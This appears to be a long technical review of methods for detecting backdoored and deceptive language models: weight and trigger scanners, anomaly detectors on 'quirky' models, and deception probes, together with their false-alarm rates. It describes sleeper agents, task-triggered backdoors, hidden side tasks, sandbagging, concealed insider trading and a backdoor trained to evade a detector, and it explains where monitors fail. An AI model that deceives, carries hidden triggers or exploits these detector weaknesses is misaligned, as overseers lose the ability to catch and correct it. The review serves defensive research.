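A separate test used 16 updates with harmless hidden rules. When a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, 13 of them renamed a variable in the code and three added a harmless header to a web request. These updates test benign quirks better than ordinary clean models do because they contain hidden conditional behaviour. The reviewer flagged none of them. In four cases its main finding concerned the harmless rule, but it put the probability of a security problem at 10% or less. This result is encouraging, but with only 16 updates, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 21%.

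The false alarms on clean updates were also persistent. Five of the seven flagged updates were flagged again when reviewed under a different brief. In a separate check, a second review of 31 pages changed no verdicts. Repeating the review and taking a majority vote would therefore remove few false alarms, because most of them come from the page rather than from chance in the reviewer's answer. On most of the wrongly flagged pages, an unrelated word such as "root" or "list" seemed to replace part of a web address.

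A short rule-based script with a fixed threshold produced more false alarms than the language model. Given the same pages, each found 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but the script also flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. On a base model about four times as large, the script with the same threshold flagged 17 of 27 clean updates. The language model flagged none of these and found all nine backdoored updates. This was a small check, but it suggests that a threshold set for one base model may be useless for another.

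The weight page also worked for only some kinds of fine-tuning. Many people use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The reviewer found none of 48 backdoored LoRA updates when it read the weight page. It found 41 when it instead read a page listing the tokens that the update had made more likely, which was made by running both models on the six example tasks. On ordinary fine-tunes, this second page raised the number of backdoors found from 40 to 46 of 47, with one false alarm on 160 separately trained clean updates.

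### Looking for triggers in the suspect's output

The Microsoft scanner described by Bullwinkel and colleagues also runs the suspect model, but it needs neither the base model nor a set of clean fine-tunes. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor. If the scanner gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often continues with a fragment of its training data, sometimes including the trigger.

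The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. It then cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few open-ended questions, and calculates how much it behaves like a trigger:

loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

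A lower loss means a better candidate. The attention term is low when the question's tokens attend little to the candidate. This counts in the candidate's favor because the poisoned models processed their triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the output becomes very predictable. The divergence term falls when the model's ordinary answer becomes less likely.

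The ten best candidates go on to a final test. The model answers 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. A score from 0 to 1 measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another. Ordinary answers have little in common, but a trigger that makes the model repeat one sentence pushes the score towards 1. The scanner raises an alarm if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

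Because this test compares the suspect with itself, an unusual learning rate should matter less than it does in a weight scan. The null model is now an assumption about behaviour, that no ordinary phrase makes a clean model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions. One of the 13 clean models, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to violating this assumption. It gave very similar answers when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the questions, and it scored just below the threshold. It may have responded to the phrase and ignored the questions. With a slightly lower threshold, the scanner would have raised one false alarm instead of none.

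The 36 detections in 41 models and the 13 clean results all concern backdoors that produce a fixed reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different test for six models that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. In this test, a candidate trigger had to at least double the share of answers with security flaws. The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six models. One of the five was a fragment of code that did not resemble the planted trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still treated it as a sign of the backdoor.

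That conclusion needs a control, because a stray piece of code at the start of a prompt could also change what a clean model writes. The paper reports results on clean models only for the test of similar answers. The code test used 20 prompts, so a rise from one flawed answer to three would trigger an alarm. Running the same fragments through clean versions of the two models would show how often alarms occur without a backdoor.

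The scanner can also fail at the start if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in one of their own backdoored models. They instead propose training a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Prompts on which the two models still differ may point to hidden behaviour.

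In effect, this method builds a separate reference model for each suspect, so the auditor does not have to find clean models trained the same way. But it responds to narrow behaviour of any origin. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on planted backdoors, on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, and on Chinese models that may censor political topics. An auditor who found a difference would still have to establish what caused it.

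### Backdoors without a trigger phrase

A trigger scanner has nothing to find if a whole task activates the hidden behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing a short verse. Its method compares the suspect with its base model on 141 tasks and measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved. Ordinary fine-tuning moves these probabilities too, so the method uses large shifts only to choose three tasks for closer inspection, not to raise an alarm, and it chooses three even for clean models. It then looks for new words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the suspect's answers to one of those tasks but in none of the base model's answers.

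Repeated new content is a more specific sign of poisoning than a shift in probabilities, and Sun and colleagues report few false alarms on clean models. However, a company might deliberately train its model to end every summary with the company's name. The method would find the same pattern in a model that an attacker had poisoned with advertising, and only something like a brief on the model's intended behavior could distinguish the two cases.

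A cautious label does not prevent false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that marked all 17 clean models "suspicious", and acknowledges that harmless adaptation and rare functional tokens can both produce anomalies.

### Old features that look new

An auditor can also compare two models by looking for concepts that exist in only one of them. A crosscoder is a small network trained on the internal activations of both models as they process the same text. It learns a shared dictionary of features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts, and describes the activations as a sum of a few features. Each feature has one vector for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the feature appears to be new, and an auditor looking for a backdoor would want to examine it.

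Some of these features are not new. Khilar cites Minder, Dumas and Nanda (2025), who identified two artefacts of the method, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. Both can arise because a standard crosscoder keeps its descriptions short by penalising the total strength of the features it uses.

Complete shrinkage happens when the penalty removes a weak feature from the base model's side. In a simplified case with one feature, let a be its true strength in a model, b the strength that the crosscoder assigns to it, and λ the size of the penalty. The crosscoder minimises:

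(a − b)² + λb

The solution is b = a − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the feature has a strength of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.25 in the base model. The crosscoder assigns it 0.7 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. Fine-tuning made an existing feature four times stronger, but in the crosscoder's output the feature appears to be absent from the base model.

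Latent decoupling can affect even a feature that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder may represent a concept with one dictionary entry in the fine-tuned model and different entries in the base model. The penalty does little to prevent this, because a shared entry with a strength of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and two separate entries, one for each model, add the same amount. The fine-tuned model's entry then has no counterpart on the base model's side, although the base model represents the same concept with other entries.

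Either artefact can make ordinary fine-tuning look to an auditor like the addition of a hidden mechanism. One safeguard is to measure directly how much of the supposedly new feature is present in the base model's activations. Another is to limit the number of active entries instead of their total strength. This removes the tie in the example, because a shared concept then uses one entry and a split concept uses two.

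Even a feature or token that really is new may have little to do with the behaviour under investigation. When Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight the scanner had read, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the scanner ranked the backdoor's trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working. The scanner had found traces of the training that installed the backdoor, but the auditor would have had to run the model to learn whether the backdoor worked.

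## Anomaly detection in deliberately quirky language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines individual outputs while a model is running and flags those the model produced in an unusual way, whereas weight scanners and trigger searches examine the model before anyone relies on it. Paul Christiano proposed the method in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what knowledge a model contains when people can't trust its answers.

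The proposal's main example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The cameras will show a diamond if it stays in the vault, or if a thief takes it and feeds them a false picture. Christiano suggests collecting cases in which the diamond really stayed and finding the internal mechanism that makes the model predict a diamond in those cases, which he calls the "normal reason". When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, the detector checks whether the same mechanism explains the prediction.

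An odd input does not necessarily raise an alarm, because the model may handle it in the usual way. A probe trained on labelled deception needs examples of bad behaviour, but this method, like other anomaly detectors, does not.

### Harmless reasons can be new too

Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, and the model later predicts a robbery that a new defence will stop. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases, so the detector may flag the defence as strongly as it would flag a faked camera picture.

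A familiar reason can also raise an alarm if it is rare. In a simplified version of the proposal, the analyst assumes that bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the trusted cases. Any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of those cases could then be the full list of good ones, so the detector flags a new case if at least one such group fails to explain it. If ε is 1% and a harmless reason accounts for 0.5% of the trusted cases, the other reasons cover 99.5% and could be the full list, so the detector flags every new case that depends on the harmless reason. Setting ε below 0.5% would prevent this, but the analyst can justify that only if the trusted cases are very clean.

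Christiano considers the alarms from rare reasons manageable and those from new situations more severe. One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. A detector could therefore look for a common cause of the two readings. The Alignment Research Center had mostly set this idea aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation.

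### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around the vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Three checks then run, one of which tests whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and change the vault's code so that the word still appears. The detector learns from trusted programs, whose checks are always right, and from untrusted ones, whose checks may be wrong.

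Of the untrusted training programs, 40% were genuine successes and 10% were fakes that passed every check, so if a detector flagged every untrusted program that passed all its checks, four out of five flags would be wrong. Roger and colleagues therefore say that a detector should not flag genuine successes, even though they fall outside the trusted set. Four of their techniques beat simple baselines on the vault programs, but none did on the dataset closest to a practical problem, where the task is to determine whether code that passes its tests is correct.

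### Alice and Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, fine-tuned each of their language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob" (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*). In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. Because the researchers planted Bob's behaviour, it serves here as the backdoor, and Alice's hard questions serve as the benign cases.

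The detector learns only from Alice's questions in the easiest quarter of the dataset. It then has to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This setup imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the experiment to many more detectors, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Several of these detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a group of points while allowing for the group's shape:

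D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x holds the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering a new question. The vector μ is the mean of the activations for the trusted questions, and the matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

For a two-dimensional example, take two activations, a and b, with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The formula becomes:

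D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But the second has a larger Mahalanobis distance (6.3, compared with 2.1 for the first) because the two activations usually rise and fall together, and the second point breaks that pattern.

If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, a threshold of about 3.0 flags 1% of similar questions. Suppose harder questions shift the activations for Alice's correct answers to around (1.5, −1.5). The distance there is 4.7, so the detector would flag almost all of these harmless questions.

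Difficulty did shift the activations in at least one of the real tasks. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection) plots activations from a middle layer of Mistral as the model answers questions about city populations. The direction of greatest variation separates Alice's questions from Bob's, and the direction of second-greatest variation largely separates Alice's easy questions from her hard ones.

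An AUROC can hide this problem because it compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions. If Alice's questions scored between 4 and 5 and Bob's between 6 and 8, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet a threshold of 3.0 would flag all of them. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the detector has learned only from easy examples. Both papers evaluate their detectors by AUROC, so they don't measure this difficulty.

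### From AUROC to alarms

The best detector in Johnston and colleagues' experiments had a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test data vary most. Its score combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance. The method is "offline", meaning it also uses the unlabelled test questions, many of which share Bob's quirk. An "online" detector has only the trusted data and must catch an anomaly the first time it appears. The best online averages were 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

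A rough conversion shows what such figures could mean for a user who accepts false alarms on 1% of Alice's hard questions. Assume that the scores for Alice and Bob follow normal distributions with the same spread and with means d standard deviations apart. Then:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

detection rate at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and 2.33 is the value that 1% of the distribution exceeds.

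| Detector | Mean AUROC | d | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, best offline | 0.936 | 2.15 | 43% |
| Mistral, best online | 0.852 | 1.48 | 20% |
| Llama, best offline | 0.791 | 1.15 | 12% |
| Llama, best online | 0.762 | 1.01 | 9% |

These detection rates are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that the real scores are normally distributed with equal spread. They also assume that the user can set the threshold on Alice's hard questions, which the detector is not supposed to have seen with labels.

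An even larger problem is that the averages hide how much performance varies by task. Llama's average AUROC of 0.791 combines 1.000 on each of five arithmetic tasks with scores from 0.386 to 0.789 on five others. If each task's AUROC is converted separately, the detector would catch practically all of Bob's arithmetic answers but only 0.3% to 12% of his answers on the other tasks. A developer who knew only the average could not tell which to expect on a new task.

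No detector worked well in every test. On Mistral, the best offline method scored 0.814 on a task about whether one sentence implies another. A detector based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model contributes to the answer, scored 0.957 on the same task. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the group's attribution methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

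Running several detectors might not help much either. Across tasks and layers, Mahalanobis distance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores from another common outlier measure. A second detector this similar would often repeat the first one's mistakes, as with the TrojAI teams' detectors. Attribution scores were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations did not improve performance.

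### Reading the name instead of the reasoning

Mallen and colleagues reported a mean AUROC of about 0.95 for their best detectors. However, every normal prompt in their data contained "Alice" and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob". A detector could therefore succeed by responding to an unfamiliar name, without detecting any difference in how the model worked out its answer.

Johnston and colleagues therefore introduced 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names and the test questions used the other twelve, so a new name no longer indicated Bob. For the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, the change made every task except modular addition harder or no easier. This suggests names had inflated some of the earlier results.

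The proportion of correct answers that were "true" also differed between the trusted and test data. In the population task, the original question is whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and smaller cities count as harder. Alice's answers were therefore all "true" on the easy examples and all "false" on the hard ones. In SciQ, a set of science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and more than 99% were "false" in the test data.

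A detector trained almost entirely on "true" answers may treat any "false" answer as abnormal, however the model reached it. On SciQ, Llama's offline detector scored 0.386, so it usually rated Alice's correct answers as more anomalous than Bob's. The change in answers may have contributed to this, but it doesn't always prevent a correct ranking. On the population task, the same method scored 1.000 with Mistral and only 0.538 with Llama.

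### Models that never became quirky

Fine-tuning did not always produce the intended quirk. Llama failed to learn it for SciQ and for a task about which hemisphere a city is in, Mistral failed on modular addition, and neither model learned it for a task about who wrote a book. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these combinations because there is no anomaly to detect when a model behaves normally. Yet their averages of 0.936 and 0.791 match the individual task results only if they included every task except the one about books. Without SciQ and the hemisphere task, Llama's average would be about 0.86.

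EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the poor detection results on Llama discouraging because Llama was still "unambiguously quirky" where detection failed. By the update's own measure, however, Llama did not show the full quirk on three of the five tasks outside arithmetic, so the stronger evidence comes from the other two, population and sentiment, and the population task has the problem of reversed answers. Failure on even one or two simple tasks is still a warning for anyone who wants to rely on the method.

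The excluded models could have been used to study false alarms. To measure these, researchers could fine-tune a model on both sets of names with correct answers throughout, then count how often the detector flags it. Neither paper reports such a test. The closest result is from Mistral on modular addition. The model had not learned to answer differently for Bob, but the offline detector still separated the two groups perfectly. Training had apparently left a difference in the model's internals that hardly affected its answers, much like the traces Khilar's scanner found of a backdoor that no longer worked.

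### Later methods

EleutherAI gave the work lower priority after these results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on trusted examples and on its own answer to a new input. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation with the trusted examples raises the new input's anomaly score.

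The new method worked much better than the Mahalanobis distance on several planted backdoors. In one, a small language model gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. On a backdoor trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.660, respectively.

Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect AUROC on quirky addition, using an offline version of the method. Their test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' because it used the original names, Alice and Bob, and its trusted and test questions were equally difficult.

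The paper also counts the method's ability to detect unfamiliar images as a success. On a standard benchmark, the online version ranked images from very different sources as more anomalous than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of about 0.90. This helps a developer who wants to know when a classifier is outside its usual range. For an investigator looking for tampering, though, an unfamiliar but harmless photograph is a false alarm, like the new defence in Christiano's vault.

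The choice of threshold is also unsettled. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it to flag, for example, 5% of the trusted examples, but this could produce far more false alarms if the real inputs are harder than the trusted ones. The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per example on Llama 3.1 8B, so they propose running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the examples it flags.

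The Alignment Research Center is still working on the explanations that Christiano's proposal requires. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the center's current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on a sample of inputs would. Anomaly detection is one intended use. Until such explanations exist, detectors have to rely on substitutes such as distance and correlation, which can change simply because a question is harder.

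## Deception probes that react to honest text

A deception probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations and produces a score meant to rise when the model is lying. Unlike EleutherAI's detectors, which learned only from examples that the researchers trusted, it also learns from examples of dishonesty.

The newest and strongest results appear in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. The team trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted the earlier conversation or a well-known fact. It then tested them on AI agents, some of which were told to carry out a hidden side task while doing a user's job. After each step, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and applied the probes to the activations there.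 The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that monitored the agents by reading their actions.

Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in real use. They compare detectors at a false-positive rate of 1% per step, but they set each threshold on the same honest steps they used to test it. If an honest session has 50 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Errors within a session probably cluster, which would lower this figure. The general question about unrequested actions produced false alarms in the longer sessions, so for those sessions the team asked about a hidden side task instead.

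### How a linear probe works

Most deception probes are simpler than the best of these. To build a linear probe, researchers run a model on honest and deceptive text and record its activations, h, at each token in one layer. They then fit a vector w, with one weight for each activation, that separates the two kinds of text. The usual method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a token comes from deceptive text:

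P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

The dot product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the boundary, and the function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To score a new answer of T tokens, many probes take the average:

score = (1/T) × Σ (w · h_t + b)

The last step is to choose a threshold, for example the score that only 1% of ordinary chats exceed.

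A simpler kind of probe uses the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one as w. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) calls this a mass-mean probe. In an invented example, a model has two activations. The first rises when the model intends to mislead, and the second when the text is about lying. The averages are (1, 1) for honest text and (3, 2) for deceptive text, so w is (2, 1). With b at zero, typical honest text scores 3 and typical deceptive text scores 8. Suppose 1% of ordinary chats score above 5.

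Now the model helps an actor rehearse a false excuse. Its activations on three tokens are (1, 4), (1, 5) and (1, 3), which score 6, 7 and 5. The average is 6, so the probe raises an alarm, although the first value in each pair stayed at its honest level. The probe gives weight to the topic because topic and intention were correlated in its training text. The ordinary chats used to set the threshold would not have revealed this.

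Averaging token scores can also hide a lie. If nine tokens of an answer score 3 and one scores 11, the average is 3.8 and the probe raises no alarm.

### A threshold set on ordinary chat

Many later studies test a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in February 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as simple factual statements, each of which appears after two opposite instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The statement has the same wording in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...". The probe ignores the statement's last five tokens, which should keep it from detecting whether the statement turns out to be true. It has to distinguish the two versions by how the instruction changed the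 activations.

The tests were more elaborate. In one, a model that had traded on inside information could hide this from its manager, and in another, a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

Apollo's team set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of answers in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and replies, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, but would not change the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

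Even a correctly set threshold controls false alarms only on text like Alpaca's. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, tried two of Apollo's probes on other kinds of honest text. One probe came from the instruction pairs, and the other from short scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Both flagged between 87% and 100% of the answers in four groups:

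- sarcastic remarks
- replies in a game of "wrong answers only"
- counterfactual statements
- lines that the model recited for an actor's rehearsal.

If one honest conversation in twenty were of this sort and the probe flagged 90% of them, its overall false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 5.5%.

False content alone does not explain the results. When the model translated or paraphrased someone else's deceptive line, both probes flagged fewer than 36% of its answers, although the content was as false as in the recitals. They also flagged fewer than 36% of answers in the voice of an alien visiting Earth, but this is weaker evidence because the alien was sometimes right. In the printed example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on scenes flagged 96% of answers, compared with 4% for the other probe.

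Natarajan and colleagues found that Apollo's standard probe design also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In one case, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

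### Probes that track obedience

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many probes can mistake truthful answers for deception because they partly measure whether the model is following instructions. They tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers that three language models gave to factual questions. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as somebody whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

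On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones reasonably well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a persona, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt, much as EleutherAI's early detectors could by detecting the name Bob. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC of their version of Apollo's instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

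Another test separates honesty from obedience. The model gets a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The test compares a correct reply that breaks the instruction, "(13)", with a wrong reply that follows it, "[11]". Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.170 here, so it rated the correct reply as more deceptive in about 83% of comparisons. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5. Post-training teaches models to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule, and a probe may learn to detect the broken rule. The Boeing answer fits this explanation, since the model told the truth despite the general intent of its instructions.

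von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on data that included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. Its AUROC under the shared persona prompts was 0.976. It also scored a perfect 1 on the bracket test, but that is unsurprising, as they had designed the training data to remove the link between truth and obedience. The persona result is better evidence that the change helped. Other confounders probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, yet scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt.

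A probe that confuses truth with obedience can make a model seem to be hiding something. Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game in which a model should tell an ally whether a secret bit is 0 or 1 and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals the two answers are always opposite, and therefore:

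AUROC for the true answer + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

For Gemma 2 9B models rewarded in training for deceiving rivals, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. The same scores give an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, recovered the true bit perfectly. It had about twice as many training examples, and the bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy. Even so, the experiment shows that a score far below chance is poor evidence that a model has learned to conceal the truth.

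A similar question applies to an older success. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", backdoored models that write vulnerable code or insult the user when a trigger appears. Its researchers found a direction for the probes by comparing activations for "yes" and "no" answers to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes had AUROCs above 0.99 without using any information about the trigger.

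Anthropic's probes may have been so successful because of how the models were made. Anthropic found that the activations prominently encoded whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour, and training a model to switch sharply between two behaviours could itself produce such a signal. The probes would then be detecting the switch, which need not involve any intent to deceive. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, a probe of this kind had an AUROC of only 0.549 on the persona answers. Anthropic had not designed it for that task, so the result shows a limit on how far the method generalises but does not contradict the original finding.

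### Which alarms are false?

To count false alarms, researchers need answers they know are honest, and honesty depends on what the model believed and intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field does not yet have the examples it needs.

The studies above disagree about whether false statements made in role-play are lies. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false statements honest because the model is openly playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false statements lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could mislead a user just as badly. Apollo's scene-trained probe therefore fails in the first study, where it flags 96% of the peasant's answers, and does well in the second, with an AUROC of 0.941 before the persona prompts were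 matched. Each definition suits a different purpose, but a false-positive rate measured under one does not apply under the other.

Intent to deceive is hard to establish even when no persona is involved. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. One test is to see whether it stops whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be repeating a trained response, and researchers would have to vary the circumstances to find out.

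A scenario in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, shows the difficulty with fictional settings. A model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that there had not, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought the situation was real.

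A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. By contrast, Gemini almost always abandoned its MASK roles when told to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was not lying when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement was false.

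Labeling mistakes can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 answers deceptive, but 30 of them are only role-play. A probe that flags the other 70 and nothing else will seem to miss 30% of the lies. A probe that flags all 100 will seem perfect, because its 30 false alarms will count as detections.

### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of intent. It collects lies and honest answers by open-weight models in several settings, which differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of these settings with Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters). The table gives the AUROCs for a logistic probe that reads activations a fifth or two-thirds of the way through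 the model's layers. As a ceiling, the last column gives the AUROC for a probe trained on half of the same setting and tested on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question.

| Setting | What counts as a lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on same setting (early layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model follows an instruction to claim a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
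| Gender secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender after training that taught it | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, multiple choice | The model picks a wrong answer when a right one could help someone do harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

The ceiling is high in three of the four settings, so the activations there differ between lies and honest answers. A direction learned from other kinds of lie often fails to separate them, and in the last row it ranks most of the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Denying hazardous knowledge fits a model's safety training, so the probe may again be scoring obedience as honesty.

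Some of the labels are also uncertain. Cooney and colleagues report mislabelled examples in the harm-pressure setting. They also tested one of the benchmark's gender-secret models, trained to believe that the user is male, on new tasks where the user's gender mattered. It assumed a male user in only 49% of cases. If the belief is that weak, some of its denials may not be lies. In an earlier version of the harm-pressure test, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, so those answers may not have been deceptive either.

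### Ranking transcripts for review

Cooney and colleagues tried to get more reliable labels by training 13 models to hold a belief and deny it, then keeping only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. Apollo's probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on ordinary models prompted to lie and 0.75 on the trained models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. On the trained models, the probe's scores still helped rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold barely separated the two.

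An imperfect probe can still help an auditor decide what to read first, because ranking text by probe score doesn't require a threshold. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak one plausible.

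If lies are rare, and under the same normal-distribution assumptions as for EleutherAI's detectors, the top 1% of a ranking with an AUROC of 0.75 would contain about 8% of the lies. The figure would be about 33% with an AUROC of 0.91, and 1% for a random sample of the same size. Even with the weaker ranking, an auditor would therefore find about eight times as many lies in the same reading time. Reading activations also takes far less compute than having a second language model examine every transcript.

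The benefit disappears if honest fiction fills the top of the list. Ranking fiction only against other fiction could reduce this problem. For Mistral's denials of hazardous knowledge, where the AUROC was 0.14, starting at the top would be worse than choosing at random.

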